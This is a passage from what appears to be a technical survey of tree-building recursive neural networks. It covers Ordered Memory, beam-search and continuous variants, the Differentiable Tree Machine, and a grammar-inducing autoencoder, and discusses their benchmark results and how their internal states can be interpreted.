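| Gated recursive cell, correct trees | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| Tree-LSTM, correct trees | 94 | 92 | 86 | 76 |
| Basic recursive network, correct trees | 98 | 97 | 96 | 86 |

On longer formulas, Ordered Memory did as well as a recursive network that used the same composition function and received the correct trees, even though Ordered Memory had to find the trees itself. On the unseen pattern, it scored nine points lower than that network. Two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stayed at about 51%, close to the score from always guessing the most common relation.

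The trees varied across five runs, with parse F1 averaging 84.3 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so at least one run must have scored below 75. Accuracy on longer formulas varied far less, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points even at twelve operations.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to how the network handles several operations in a row, which can be merged correctly in more than one order. For "f and not a", the reference tree first joins "not" with "a", then adds "and", then "f". A network could instead join "f" with "and", join "not" with "a", and combine the two results. Leaving out the whole formula, each tree has two groups and only "not a" appears in both, so the F1 is 50. But both orders work, provided that the state for "f and" can represent an unfinished operation until it is combined with "not a".

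These trees are valid, but their nodes have to be read differently. The node "and not a" stands for something to add to a formula on its left, while "f and" stands for a formula with a gap on its right. Someone who has learned to read one trained network can't assume that the next run contains the same kinds of node, so readings are harder to check against each other, even if every run reaches the right answers.

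### ListOps and a replication

ListOps leaves less room for alternative trees. All three of Shen and colleagues' runs reached about 99.9% accuracy with the correct trees. The memory had 21 slots, each holding 128 numbers.

The gated recursive cell was essential as the composition function. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with the basic composition function, accuracy fell to 63.1% on ListOps. On logical formulas, accuracy fell to 69% with seven operations and to 53% with twelve, near the score from guessing. The basic function can handle the logic, since it scored 96% on the longest formulas when given the correct trees, and it failed only when the network also had to find the trees.

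One possible reason is that Ordered Memory repeats its merge through many slots for every token, and the gates may help information and gradients pass through unchanged. Shen and colleagues don't report the parse F1 for the weaker version, so it isn't clear whether that version built the wrong trees or built the right trees but computed the wrong values on them.

Borisov and colleagues repeated the full ListOps experiment and got 99.93%. With only 20,000 examples, accuracy on the usual version of the task fell to 61%. The same number was enough on a version that added operations for the first item, the last item and the product, where the network reached 92.2% after 50 passes through the data and 97.8% after 100. They suspect that the new operations were easier or that the expressions had a different depth. So the amount of data the network needs depends heavily on the expressions, and adding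 operations doesn't necessarily make the task harder. They measured only accuracy and did not compare the trees.

### Longer expressions

The original ListOps test says little about how well the memory holds up over long stretches. Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, trained Ordered Memory on expressions of up to 100 tokens and tested it on much longer ones. They also tested the same composition function with the correct trees, and with a fixed order from left to right. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs, in percent:

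| Test expressions | Ordered Memory | Correct trees | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 99.9 | 99.95 | 84.1 |
| 200–300 tokens | 99.6 | 99.9 | 33.9 |
| 500–600 tokens | 92.7 | 99.9 | 20.2 |
| 900–1,000 tokens | 76.9 | 100 | 15.1 |

The composition function can evidently cope with 1,000 tokens, so the problem lies in finding the tree or in keeping the slots' contents uncorrupted. Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that small errors from the soft updates build up. That fits the arithmetic above. It also fits the result for Havrylov and colleagues' network, which makes hard decisions and lost little accuracy at these lengths. But another soft network in the same comparison scored 98%, so soft decisions don't always cause such a drop.

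Results also varied a lot between runs. Chowdhury and Caragea trained the network ten more times, on a new set of 100,000 shallower expressions. Accuracy averaged 99.94% with almost no variation on tests of up to 100 tokens, but 61.9% with a standard deviation of 29.1 points on tests of 900 to 1,000 tokens. Networks that perform equally well on short expressions can therefore learn quite different solutions, some of which must be much less exact than others. It would be useful to know whether the runs that failed had less sharp pointers. If they did, high accuracy on short tests would be a poor reason to trust a slot's contents.

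Chowdhury and Caragea also tested lists with more items than the training lists, which had at most five. On lists of ten, Ordered Memory scored 84.2%, and the network with the correct trees scored 80.5%. They conclude that better parsing can't be the only reason for Ordered Memory's success. But with 15 items, the network with the correct trees was ahead again, at 79% to 75.1%, so the evidence for an advantage beyond parsing is thin. If the advantage is real, the extracted tree and the composition function don't fully describe what Ordered Memory computes.

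### What the slots hold

Shen and colleagues argue that the network has learned both a good composition function and where to apply it. Their evidence is the trees and the accuracy on new kinds of formula. They didn't train a probe to find out what a slot contains, or change a slot to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The replication also concentrated on accuracy, as did Chowdhury and Caragea's tests of the network.

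Researchers could run both experiments on the running example, [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0], but with a sharp pointer they would have to look for the state for [MIN 4 7] among the candidates. It first appears there when the network reads the inner closing bracket. In the same step, the network merges it with "[MAX 2 3" to make the next candidate. When the 0 arrives, the pointer selects this larger candidate, and the network never uses the state for the inner list again.

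A probe should therefore find a 4 in that one candidate at that one step. It would have to skip the many candidates that never become part of the tree, such as "[MAX 2 3 [MIN 4", which can be identified only from the pointer's next move. Chowdhury and Caragea say their own network has the advantage of supplying a state for every node of its tree, which Ordered Memory doesn't do. A person can collect the states from Ordered Memory's candidates if the pointer is sharp, but otherwise some nodes have no clean state.

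Timing also matters for the swap described earlier, which replaces the state for [MIN 4 7] with the state for [MIN 8 9]. Researchers would have to make the swap before the network merges the [MIN 4 7] state with "[MAX 2 3". One merge later, the larger candidate would already contain the old digit, so the answer would stay at 4 even if the network worked as intended.

The swap could fail here even if the network can solve the new expression, unlike in a strictly recursive network. Weak pointer weights let other mixtures of the inner tokens into the memory, and the digits can influence where the pointer goes. A successful swap would therefore be evidence that the information passes through the intended state.

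### Film reviews without trees

Shen and colleagues also trained Ordered Memory on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It classified 90.4% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, and 52.2% when choosing among five classes. With word vectors from the language model ELMo, the scores rose to 92.0% and 55.2%. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM, whose trees look nothing like English grammar, had scored 90.7% and 53.7%. A large pretrained language model had the best two-class score in their comparison, 95.6%.

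The tree seems to add little here. In Chowdhury and Caragea's tests with five classes, Ordered Memory scored 52.3%, while the same composition function applied strictly from left to right scored 52.2%. On natural language inference, the gap was slightly larger, 72.5% to 71.2%.

*Ordered Memory* (2019) doesn't show trees for real sentences alongside these scores. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called the sentiment results "a bit disappointing", partly because nothing showed what structure the network used. The same reviewer warned that finding trees in clean artificial data doesn't guarantee finding them in natural text. Another objected that the experiments didn't show that the network learns how real language fits together, and still had this concern after recommending acceptance. In its summary of the discussion, NeurIPS also named the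 shortage of experiments on real data as perhaps the main weakness. A later language model uses the same kind of memory, but studying it can't reveal what trees this network built for film reviews.

The reviewers also raised two practical points. The first was how Ordered Memory compares with other soft stacks, such as Joulin and Mikolov's, which Shen and colleagues had criticized but not tested on these tasks. Their argument about blurring is plausible, but no direct comparison supports it. The second was the number of merges. A tree over the nine tokens of the running example needs eight merges, while Ordered Memory with 21 slots could perform up to 189. Shen and colleagues skip merges whose results would have practically no weight, but the network is still slow. On 100 expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, Chowdhury and Caragea measured 38 minutes for Ordered Memory and 3.5 for their version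 of the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, though Ordered Memory used 0.35 gigabytes of memory compared with 5.45.

### Subtasks in place of phrases

A related network applies the same idea to actions. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network*, trained an agent to imitate demonstrations, then used the agent's memory to find where one subtask ended and the next began. To build a bridge in a simple grid world, for example, the agent has to get wood, get grass and go to a factory. The demonstrations contain the moves but don't mark these subtasks.

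The memory is a stack of subtasks. The highest slot stands for the whole task, and the agent takes its next action from the lowest one. At each step, the network estimates the probability that each slot's subtask is complete. The pointer should be on the lowest unfinished subtask. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 from the lowest slot up, the lowest slot gets a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the middle slot gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the highest gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the average position is about 2.1, counting from the lowest slot as 1. When a small subtask ends, the pointer should rise, so a peak in the average position marks a boundary.

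Lu and colleagues tested this in the grid world, with either a full or a limited view of the surroundings, and on a simulated robot arm that presses number keys. Alignment is the percentage of time steps assigned to the correct subtask. They compared their network with compILE, an earlier method for splitting demonstrations into parts:

| Network | Grid world, full view | Grid world, limited view | Robot arm |
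|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory Policy Network | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| compILE | 86 | 54 | 45 |

In the grid world with a full view, compILE did slightly better (97 compared with 95) on another score, which counts a boundary as correct if it is at most one step off. The scores also depend on the user telling the method how many subtasks to look for. Every training demonstration ended with a special "done" action, a hint that taught the pointer to rise at the end. Without this action, the network still found some structure, but the alignment was much worse.

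Giving the network the order of the subtasks raised alignment from 93% to 97% with a full view, but lowered it from 84% to 72% with a limited view and from 87% to 82% on the robot arm. Lu and colleagues blame the drops on the simple way they fed in this information.

The network's boundaries were also readable even when it hadn't mastered the task. On the robot arm task, they matched the real boundaries well, although none of the agents earned the maximum reward.

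As with the trees, people read the pointer here, not the contents of the slots. The pointer shows when a subtask ends, but not whether the agent was fetching wood or grass. In some grid-world runs, the network also grouped the first two subtasks together and the last two together, adding a level that the reference division didn't have. Lu and colleagues don't test whether the agent depends on this grouping. They could do so by forcing the pointer up in the middle of a subtask and checking whether the agent moves on to the next one.

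## Later recursive networks: gradual merging, beam search and tree memories

Ordered Memory lost accuracy on very long expressions, possibly because its soft updates let small errors build up. Three later designs help show how much sharp decisions matter, because each blends something different. The Continuous Recursive Neural Network can blend every merge. Beam Tree recursion keeps several hard trees and blends only their final results. The Differentiable Tree Machine stores whole trees and blends a few named operations on them.

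### Merging by degrees

In *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021) give each token a position that it keeps throughout the computation. When two neighbours merge, the parent's state goes into the right-hand position, and the left-hand position switches off. Each position has an "existential probability" e, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the position switches off.

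In each round, a small network computes the probability c that a position merges into its right neighbour. The update rule is:

new right state = c · merge(left state, right state) + (1 − c) · right state

new e of the left position = (1 − c) · e

If every c is exactly 0 or 1, this is an ordinary recursive network, except that it can perform several merges in one round. The running example, [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0], then takes six rounds to perform its eight merges. In the first round, "[MAX" merges into the 2 and "[MIN" into the 4. The 3 and the 7 join their lists in the second round, and the inner list closes in the third. The last three rounds join the two lists, add the 0 and close the outer list.

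Suppose c is only 0.9 when the inner list should close. The state at the closing bracket's position is then 0.9 times the state for [MIN 4 7] plus 0.1 times the state for a lone bracket. The unfinished list "[MIN 4 7" also remains, with an existential probability of 0.1.

In the next round, the network finds the left neighbour of the bracket's position. It moves left, adding up existential probabilities until they reach 1, and uses these probabilities as weights. This neighbour is 0.1 of "[MIN 4 7" and 0.9 of "[MAX 2 3", so both inputs to the next merge are now mixtures.

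Two merges that share a position can't both belong to the same round of a tree, so the network makes neighbouring positions compete. If u is a position's score, its merge probability is:

c = eᵘ / (eᵘ + e^(left neighbour's u) + e^(right neighbour's u) + 1)

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm. Because adjacent positions compete, two with the same score cannot both have a probability above one half. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea removed this competition, average accuracy on ListOps fell from 99.6% to 90.8%, and the standard deviation over five runs rose from 0.3 to 16.3 points.

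To extract a tree after training, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea add up each position's merge probabilities over the rounds and count the position as merged once the total reaches 0.5. As with Ordered Memory, the extracted tree looks definite even if the probabilities aren't close to 0 or 1, and Ray Chowdhury and Caragea don't report how close they end up. Training includes a penalty for positions still partly switched on at the end, but removing it barely changed the accuracy.

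The best evidence for sharp merges is indirect. Although the network was trained on expressions of up to 100 tokens, it averaged 96.8% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, where vague merges would probably have lowered its score a lot. It also scored 92% on logical formulas that contained an unseen pattern, compared with 81% for Ordered Memory.

A person can thus read a tree from this network and use the merge probabilities to judge how far to trust it. The contents of the nodes are as hard to read as in any other recursive network. If the merge probabilities are vague, the contents are even harder to read, because a position may hold parts of several nodes.

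### Keeping several trees

Chowdhury and Caragea postponed the blending in the work that supplied the earlier tests of Ordered Memory. Their Beam Tree network adds beam search to the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's procedure, so it keeps the five best partial trees instead of committing to a single merge at each step.

The first round of the running example has eight possible merges, and the network keeps the five most probable. Each of the resulting partial trees has seven possible merges in the second round. The network takes the best five from each, which makes 25 candidates, and keeps the five with the highest total scores. A tree's total score is the sum of its merges' log probabilities. At the end, the network averages the five root states with weights that depend on the total scores.

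In the earlier two-merge example, a beam of two would keep both trees, one with a 4 and one with a 7, and average their results to 6.2, the same number as soft blending. But soft blending passes the 6.2 on to later merges, whereas Beam Tree recursion keeps the 4 and the 7 in separate trees and averages only the final results. That average still changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network to prefer the correct merge.

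Trees that drop out of the beam provide no gradient. A variant called OneSoft therefore fills the last place in the beam with a weighted mixture of all the candidates that would otherwise drop out, but only during training. With a beam of two, this raised the median accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens from 50.2% to 91%.

When Chowdhury and Caragea blended more, softly mixing all the candidates in every round, accuracy fell sharply, to 69% on the original test and 29.4% on the longest expressions. Averaging the results of five independent copies of the one-tree procedure gave only 25.1% on the longest expressions. So the benefit seems to come from making whole trees compete, not merely from trying several.

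### A cheaper version

The original Beam Tree network needs a lot of memory because it computes a full parent state for every candidate pair to score it. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) scores each pair directly from its two children's states and computes the parent state only for the pairs it selects. The scorer also uses only the first 64 of the 128 numbers in each child's state.

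The table compares the networks on ListOps after training on expressions of up to 100 tokens, with at most five items per list. All of them use the gated recursive cell from Ordered Memory as their composition function. Most of the accuracies are means of three runs, so the figures for Ordered Memory differ slightly from the medians given earlier. The last two columns show the time and memory needed for 100 expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens.

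| Network | Original test | 900–1,000 tokens | Lists of 15 items | Minutes | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard tree (Gumbel) | 75.0% | 37.5% | 51.4% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 38.2 | 0.4 |
| Continuous network | 99.7% | 94.9% | 43.7% | 8.0 | 42.8 |
| Beam Tree | 99.4% | 88.4% | 59.1% | 5.1 | 27.3 |
| Beam Tree with OneSoft | 99.6% | 92.2% | 63.1% | 7.1 | 43.0 |
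| Efficient Beam Tree | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.6% | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Correct trees | 99.9% | 100% | 79.5% | – | – |

The efficient version used about a tenth of the memory and was more accurate. On lists of 15 items, it did as well as the network with the correct trees, so the remaining errors there may come from the composition function rather than the choice of tree.

Whether a network makes hard or soft decisions doesn't determine its accuracy on long expressions. The network that commits to a single hard tree did worst, and the continuous network, which can blend every merge, came second among the networks that find their own trees. High accuracy on long expressions doesn't guarantee high accuracy on long lists, where the continuous network fell to 43.7%, far behind Ordered Memory.

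Greater nesting depth alone caused few errors. Chowdhury and Caragea also trained networks on expressions nested up to six levels deep and tested them on ones nested eight to ten levels deep. Ordered Memory, the continuous network and Beam Tree all had median accuracies of at least 99.9%.

The differences appeared when the expressions were also much longer. Over ten runs on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, Beam Tree averaged 97.9% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, while Ordered Memory's results in the same test were erratic. The Neural Data Router, a transformer designed for such tasks, reached 96.7% on short expressions with eight to ten levels, using ten times as much training data, but only 22.1% on the longest expressions.

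### Reading a beam

Each node state in a Beam Tree network comes from one merge, so a person can probe it without separating a mixture. But the network holds five trees, and a node in one may be missing from another.

Chowdhury and Caragea illustrate this with the sentence "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", using a network trained on natural language inference. Trees with a total weight of 0.40 join "an elephant" to "I shot" first, which suggests that the shooter is wearing the pajamas. A tree with a weight of 0.19 joins "an elephant" to "in my pajamas" first, which suggests that the elephant is wearing them. The remaining 0.40 goes to a tree containing the groups "shot an" and "elephant in", which fits neither reading.

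They added up the weights of identical trees, so each of the five places in the beam must have had a weight of about 0.2. Reading only the top tree would therefore leave out more than half of what went into the answer. Researchers who wanted to test the state for "an elephant" by swapping it would have to make the swap in three of the five trees, because the other two have no such state.

The problem may be much smaller on ListOps. The network can build the correct tree for the running example in ten orders, because it can alternate between the two lists until the inner one closes. The order doesn't affect the final state, so the beam could contain five copies of the correct tree, and averaging them would change nothing. Counting the distinct trees in the beam would test this better than looking at the weights alone.

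Chowdhury and Caragea warn that even a correct tree may not show how the network works, because the composition function can organise its states in a way that partly overrides the parser's decisions. For example, a state built from "shot an" could keep the two words separate until the network has read "elephant".

In the efficient version, only the first 64 numbers of a state influence the choice of merges, so training should push information about structure into them. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea reason that parsing only requires knowing that something is a number, while arithmetic requires knowing which number it is. This suggests looking for a node's type in the first half of its state and its value in the second.

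The division is looser than in Havrylov and colleagues' network, which has a separate parser. Nothing prevents the first 64 numbers from encoding the digit, and the composition function uses all 128. Probing each half separately for digits would show how far the two kinds of information are separated.

### A memory of whole trees

In the networks described so far, a node state is a learned code that people have to decipher. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* by fixing in advance how vectors represent trees. Their Differentiable Tree Machine turns one tree into another, for example a sentence's grammatical tree into a logical form.

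The representation works like a table with one row for every possible position in a tree, where each row holds the vector of the symbol at that position. Formally, position i has a vector rᵢ, and the vectors for different positions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. If fᵢ is the vector of the symbol at position i, the whole tree is:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Multiplying T by rᵢ gives back exactly fᵢ, because all the other terms vanish, so people can decode a stored tree with a fixed formula, without a trained probe.

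The machine has three operations, which come from the programming language Lisp. "Left" takes out the subtree on the left of the root, "right" takes out the one on the right, and "join" puts two trees under a new root symbol. Each is a fixed linear function of the tree's vector. One step computes:

new tree = w₁ · left(A) + w₂ · right(B) + w₃ · join(C, D, new root)

The three weights add up to 1. A, B, C and D are weighted averages of the trees in memory. A transformer layer acts as the controller and sets all these weights and the new root symbol. The machine adds each new tree to its memory, and the last tree is its output.

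One of the test sentences is "some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey". In the required logical form, the verb comes first, followed by a group, labelled ARGS, that contains the two noun phrases. With sharp weights, the shortest solution takes six steps:

| Step | Operation | New tree in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input | – | (some crocodile) (washed (our happy thin donkey)) |
| 1 | Left of the input | some crocodile |
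| 2 | Right of the input | washed (our happy thin donkey) |
| 3 | Left of tree 2 | washed |
| 4 | Right of tree 2 | our happy thin donkey |
| 5 | Join trees 1 and 4 under ARGS | (some crocodile) (our happy thin donkey) |
| 6 | Join trees 3 and 5 under the root of the logical form | washed ((some crocodile) (our happy thin donkey)) |

A person can read both the operation and the resulting tree at every step. The machine runs for a fixed number of steps, which Soulos and colleagues set to two more than the minimum or to twice that number, so a reader has to trace back from the last tree to see which steps contributed to it.

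This only works if the weights are sharp. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a memory slot would contain a blend of two trees, and picking the nearest symbol at each position could still produce a plausible-looking tree. Soulos and colleagues report that the machine blends heavily early in training but eventually uses one operation on one stored tree at each step, although training doesn't explicitly reward this.

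Training failed when the machine had to make sharp choices from the start. When Gumbel noise forced it to choose a single operation at each step, it got 0% right even on the training data. When the noise forced only the choice of trees, accuracy averaged about 9%. The readable hard decisions here came from training with soft choices, as also seems to have happened in the continuous network.

### Unseen structures

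The four tasks each had 10,000 training examples, with at most two adjectives per sentence. One test used new adjectives, and another used three or four adjectives, which produced deeper trees with positions that never appeared in training. On the three tasks that rearrange sentences, the machine scored 100% on both tests. Four other networks, including a transformer and two designed for trees, scored 0% with new adjectives and at most 19% with three or four adjectives.

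On the fourth task, the root of the input tree specifies a sequence of left and right operations to carry out. The machine scored 93% on unseen structures, compared with 74% for the best of the other networks. These figures leave out any training run that failed to reach 90% on the training data, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the machine trains.

The fixed operations were essential for handling unseen structures. When Soulos and colleagues replaced them with learned ones, the machine scored only 35% on those structures, though it still scored 99% with new adjectives.

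In *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024), Thomm, Hersche and colleagues reproduced the main results but interpreted them differently. They argue that the machine succeeds because the changes in these tests don't affect its operations, and that it hasn't learned to generalise. In the donkey example, step 4 moves the whole noun phrase at once, so the same six steps work for two adjectives or four. As evidence, they report that the machine generalised less well to unseen cases on a new task, reversing a tree.

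This limits the claim about generalisation more than the claim about readability. A person can easily understand a program that handles phrases of any size without examining their contents. But the steps don't show why the controller chose them, and the controller is an ordinary transformer that receives a compressed version of every tree in memory. If researchers replaced "some crocodile" with another phrase after step 1, the new phrase should appear in the answer, unless the change led the controller to choose different steps.

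The steps can also reveal unexpected solutions. To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, the machine must add "was" and "by", but it has no operation for creating a word from nothing. Soulos and colleagues traced a 28-step example and found that the machine got an empty tree by taking the right subtree of a tree that had none, then joined two empty trees under the new word.

Thomm and colleagues also changed the controller. The original uses a separate transformer layer for each step, so it grows with the number of steps. Theirs uses the same 16 layers at every step and mixes the layers' outputs, which in one comparison reduced the learned weights from 47 million to 27 million. Their version can also learn when to stop, though it learns one stopping point for each task, not for each input. With this addition, it still scored between 94% and 99% on unseen structures.

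### The sparse version and real questions

The original machine reserves space for every possible position, and the number of positions doubles with each level of the tree. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) store only the occupied positions and number them. The root is 1, its left child is 2 and its right child is 3. To take the left subtree, the model keeps the even numbers and halves them, so 2 becomes 1, the new root.

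This, together with a more compact way of passing trees to the controller, cut the number of learned weights from 72 million to 1 million. It also made the machine about 13 times faster, and the best run still scored 100% on unseen structures.

Work on the sparse version also showed that the final weights are not perfectly sharp. Soulos and colleagues note that no operation's weight reaches exactly zero, so every step leaves faint traces of other trees, and repeated joins fill the memory with them. They therefore kept only the 1,024 strongest positions in each tree. This reduced memory use from 9.7 to 1.8 gigabytes, but accuracy on unseen structures fell to 95%.

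The finished trees in this task have only a few dozen nodes, so the limit should mostly remove traces. The drop could mean that the machine had been using some of these traces, or that removing them interfered with training. Comparing one trained machine's answers with and without the limit would help decide between these explanations.

The sparse machine can also process plain sequences. It treats each word as a single-node tree and builds larger trees using only the join operation. On SCAN, an artificial task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions, it scored 99% on commands containing a word absent from its training data, while transformers scored 0%.

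On longer SCAN sequences, the machine scored 75% when a parser supplied trees for the target outputs during training, but only 6% when the outputs had a generic tree shape. It needed people to supply meaningful output structure for this test.

The test closest to ordinary language was GeoQuery, a collection of questions that people wrote in English, each paired with a database query. The brackets in the query provide the output tree. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best of five runs:

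| Network | Questions like those in training | Longer examples | New sentence patterns | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse tree machine | 73 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| Transformer | 88 | 26 | 79 | 40 |

The tree machine did worse in every column, and much worse on new sentence patterns. Soulos and colleagues suggest that about 500 varied training examples were too few for it to find the underlying structure. But the transformer had the same examples, so the shortage of data can explain the gap only if the tree machine needs more data than a transformer.

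## A compression model that finds a small grammar

The networks so far all learned from answers, such as the value of an expression or the output tree for a sentence. The network in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, by Murat Kemal and Robert Lieck, learns from sentences alone. It compresses each sentence into a single vector and must then reconstruct the words from it. Kemal and Lieck hypothesise that merging a sentence phrase by phrase is the most efficient way to fit it into a small vector, so a network that learns to compress sentences should also learn grammar.

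*Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* started from the same hypothesis in 2019. But its network, DIORA, predicts each word from vectors for the rest of the sentence, so it never has to reconstruct the whole sentence from a single vector.

The new network found the grammar of a tiny invented language, but only from some random starting points. Getting a reliable result took 24 networks, a vote and a second round of training.

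### Merging and unmerging

The merger is an ordinary composition function. The unmerger does the reverse, predicting the two children from the parent. For "she runs quickly", the merger might combine "runs" with "quickly" and then add "she". The unmerger splits the resulting vector into "she" and a phrase, then splits the phrase. A final layer turns each recovered state into a word. Kemal and Lieck kept this layer weak so that it couldn't make up for a badly chosen tree.

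This design offers an unusual way to read a node state, which is to start the unmerger at any node and see which words come out. This shows the phrase's wording but not what the phrase contributes to the sentence.

The unmerger receives none of the intermediate states, but it does receive the tree, which can also carry information about the sentence. An eight-word sentence has 429 possible trees, so the choice of tree can carry up to 8.7 bits. The dataset contains only 1,370 different sentences, so 10.4 bits are enough to identify any of them. In principle, much of the information about a sentence could reach the unmerger through the tree instead of the vector.

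### Scoring a three-word sentence

To choose a tree, the network measures how well each merge can be undone. It merges two states, unmerges the result, and takes the squared difference between the recovered children and the real ones as the error. Single words score 0, and a longer stretch of words gets the score:

score = ln Σ exp(left score + right score − error)

The sum covers every way of splitting the stretch in two. With made-up errors, the possible merges for "she runs quickly" are:

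| Merge | Error |
|---|---|
| she + runs | 0.9 |
| (she runs) + quickly | 0.6 |
| runs + quickly | 0.2 |
| she + (runs quickly) | 0.3 |

The tree that joins "she runs" first has a total of −0.9 − 0.6 = −1.5, and the tree that joins "runs quickly" first has −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. The sentence's score is ln(e^−1.5 + e^−0.5), or about −0.19. The second tree supplies 73% of the sum inside the logarithm, so it also gets 73% of the gradient when training raises the score.

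Longer sentences have too many trees to score one by one, but the trees share parts, so dynamic programming can compute each stretch of words once and reuse the result. An eight-word sentence then needs 84 merges, compared with 3,003 for building all 429 trees separately.

The network still passes only one vector up from each stretch. During training, it picks a split with Gumbel noise and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradient. With four or more words, the sum doesn't quite cover every tree, because a larger merge uses only the chosen version of each part. After training, the network follows the highest-scoring splits down from the root to get a single tree.

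### What the penalty limits

Training raises the sentence's score, reduces errors in the rebuilt words, and penalises the KL divergence of every state from a standard distribution. The score also favours merges that are easy to undo, so compression isn't quite the only pressure towards structure. Training can raise the score by changing the children's states to make their merge easier to undo. Kemal and Lieck prevent this in their second round of training because it could favour easily undone merges over grammatical ones.

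The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it keeps the numbers small but limits the information in them only if the states are noisy. *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) adds noise to the word vectors it compresses, but the first-round networks of Kemal and Lieck compute with the means and add none. For an entry with mean μ and spread σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If nothing uses the spread, it can settle at 1, which leaves ½μ². An entry of 0.02 then adds almost nothing to the penalty, yet later steps can scale it up and recover whatever it encodes.

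Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, raise the same objection to penalizing the size of a network's weights. They compress the description of the network instead. Their measure adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data with its help. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes many because it has to be written as a long fraction.

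Abudy and colleagues started with small recurrent networks that solved artificial grammar tasks perfectly, then let a search program alter them. On strings with two kinds of matched brackets, the description-length penalty left the test loss 2% above the optimum, compared with 21% for a penalty on squared weights. On nested sums, it shortened the network's description from 967 bits to 431 without harming its predictions. However, description length has no usable gradient, so they had to rely on random changes and selection.

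Keeping the network's description short favours a small set of rules. The penalty in the merging network applies to the states for each sentence, so it doesn't directly discourage a complicated grammar stored in the weights.

### A grammar with several right answers

The invented language has 19 words in six categories, such as subjects, verbs and adverbs. Its sentences are two to eight words long, and 63% of them have more than one valid tree. Eight-word sentences have 10.8 valid trees on average.

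This matters for scoring. In the English sentence "she often runs quickly", "often" could attach to "runs" or to "runs quickly". If the reference tree has one attachment and the network produces the other, the trees share one of their two groups and the parse F1 is 50, although neither tree is wrong.

Kemal and Lieck therefore count how often the network's tree is valid under the grammar, whether or not it matches the reference. This is still a demanding test. Random trees are valid 15% of the time overall and about 3% of the time for eight-word sentences. Right-branching trees are valid 42% of the time overall, because the grammar always splits off a one-word subject first, but their rate falls from 100% for three-word sentences to 8% for eight-word ones.

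The network cannot match every reference tree in the test set, because it gives each sentence only one tree and some sentences have several references. A sentence appears once for each tree that the program sampled for it, so the main test set has 174 examples but only 137 different sentences. Even a perfect parser could therefore match no more than 79% of the examples.

### The same network from different seeds

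Single networks trained with identical data and settings found valid trees for anywhere from 1% to 100% of the test examples. Kemal and Lieck trained networks in pools of 24, and the median ranged from 24% to 55% across the four pools that shared the same data. In the worst of these pools, a typical network did worse than right-branching trees. Changing the penalty, the size of the states or the learning rate didn't solve the problem.

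Kemal and Lieck think training settles in different local optima. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (Park and Kim, 2024) gives a more specific explanation for a related family of models, which learn explicit grammar rules and also sum over all trees. Two grammars can give every sentence the same probability but give the highest probability to different trees, so they have the same training loss.

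The three-word example has the same weakness. If the two trees swapped errors, the score would still be −0.19, but the network would prefer "she runs" as a phrase. Park and Kim prove their result only for a simplified case in which the grammar can't distinguish between words. For full grammars, they trained a model from 32 seeds and found almost no correlation between its loss and the quality of its trees. Having to rebuild the words might break such ties in the merging network, but evidently doesn't do so reliably.

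### Turning 24 networks into one

Picking out the good networks by their accuracy requires reference trees. Kemal and Lieck instead measure how often each network's trees are identical to those of the others, assuming that good networks agree while bad ones fail in different ways. Agreement correlated well with the share of valid trees, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

They keep the eight networks that agree most and combine their trees using a method from *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shayegh, Cao and colleagues, 2023). Each group of words gets one vote for every network whose tree contains it, and dynamic programming finds the tree with the most votes in total.

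Suppose eight networks parse a five-word sentence, numbered 1 to 5. Five of them find valid trees but disagree about the details, while three make the same mistake:

| Tree | Networks proposing it | Total votes for its groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ((2 3) (4 5)) | 2 | 10 |
| 1 (2 ((3 4) 5)) | 2 | 10 |
| 1 (2 (3 (4 5))) | 1 | 11 |
| (((1 2) 3) 4) 5, wrong | 3 | 9 |

A vote on whole trees would choose the wrong tree. Voting on groups chooses the third tree, which only one network proposed, because its groups also appear in other networks' trees. In the actual experiment, voting on groups raised the average share of valid trees from 87% to 93% over seven pools, and from 62% to 89% in the pool where whole-tree voting did worst.

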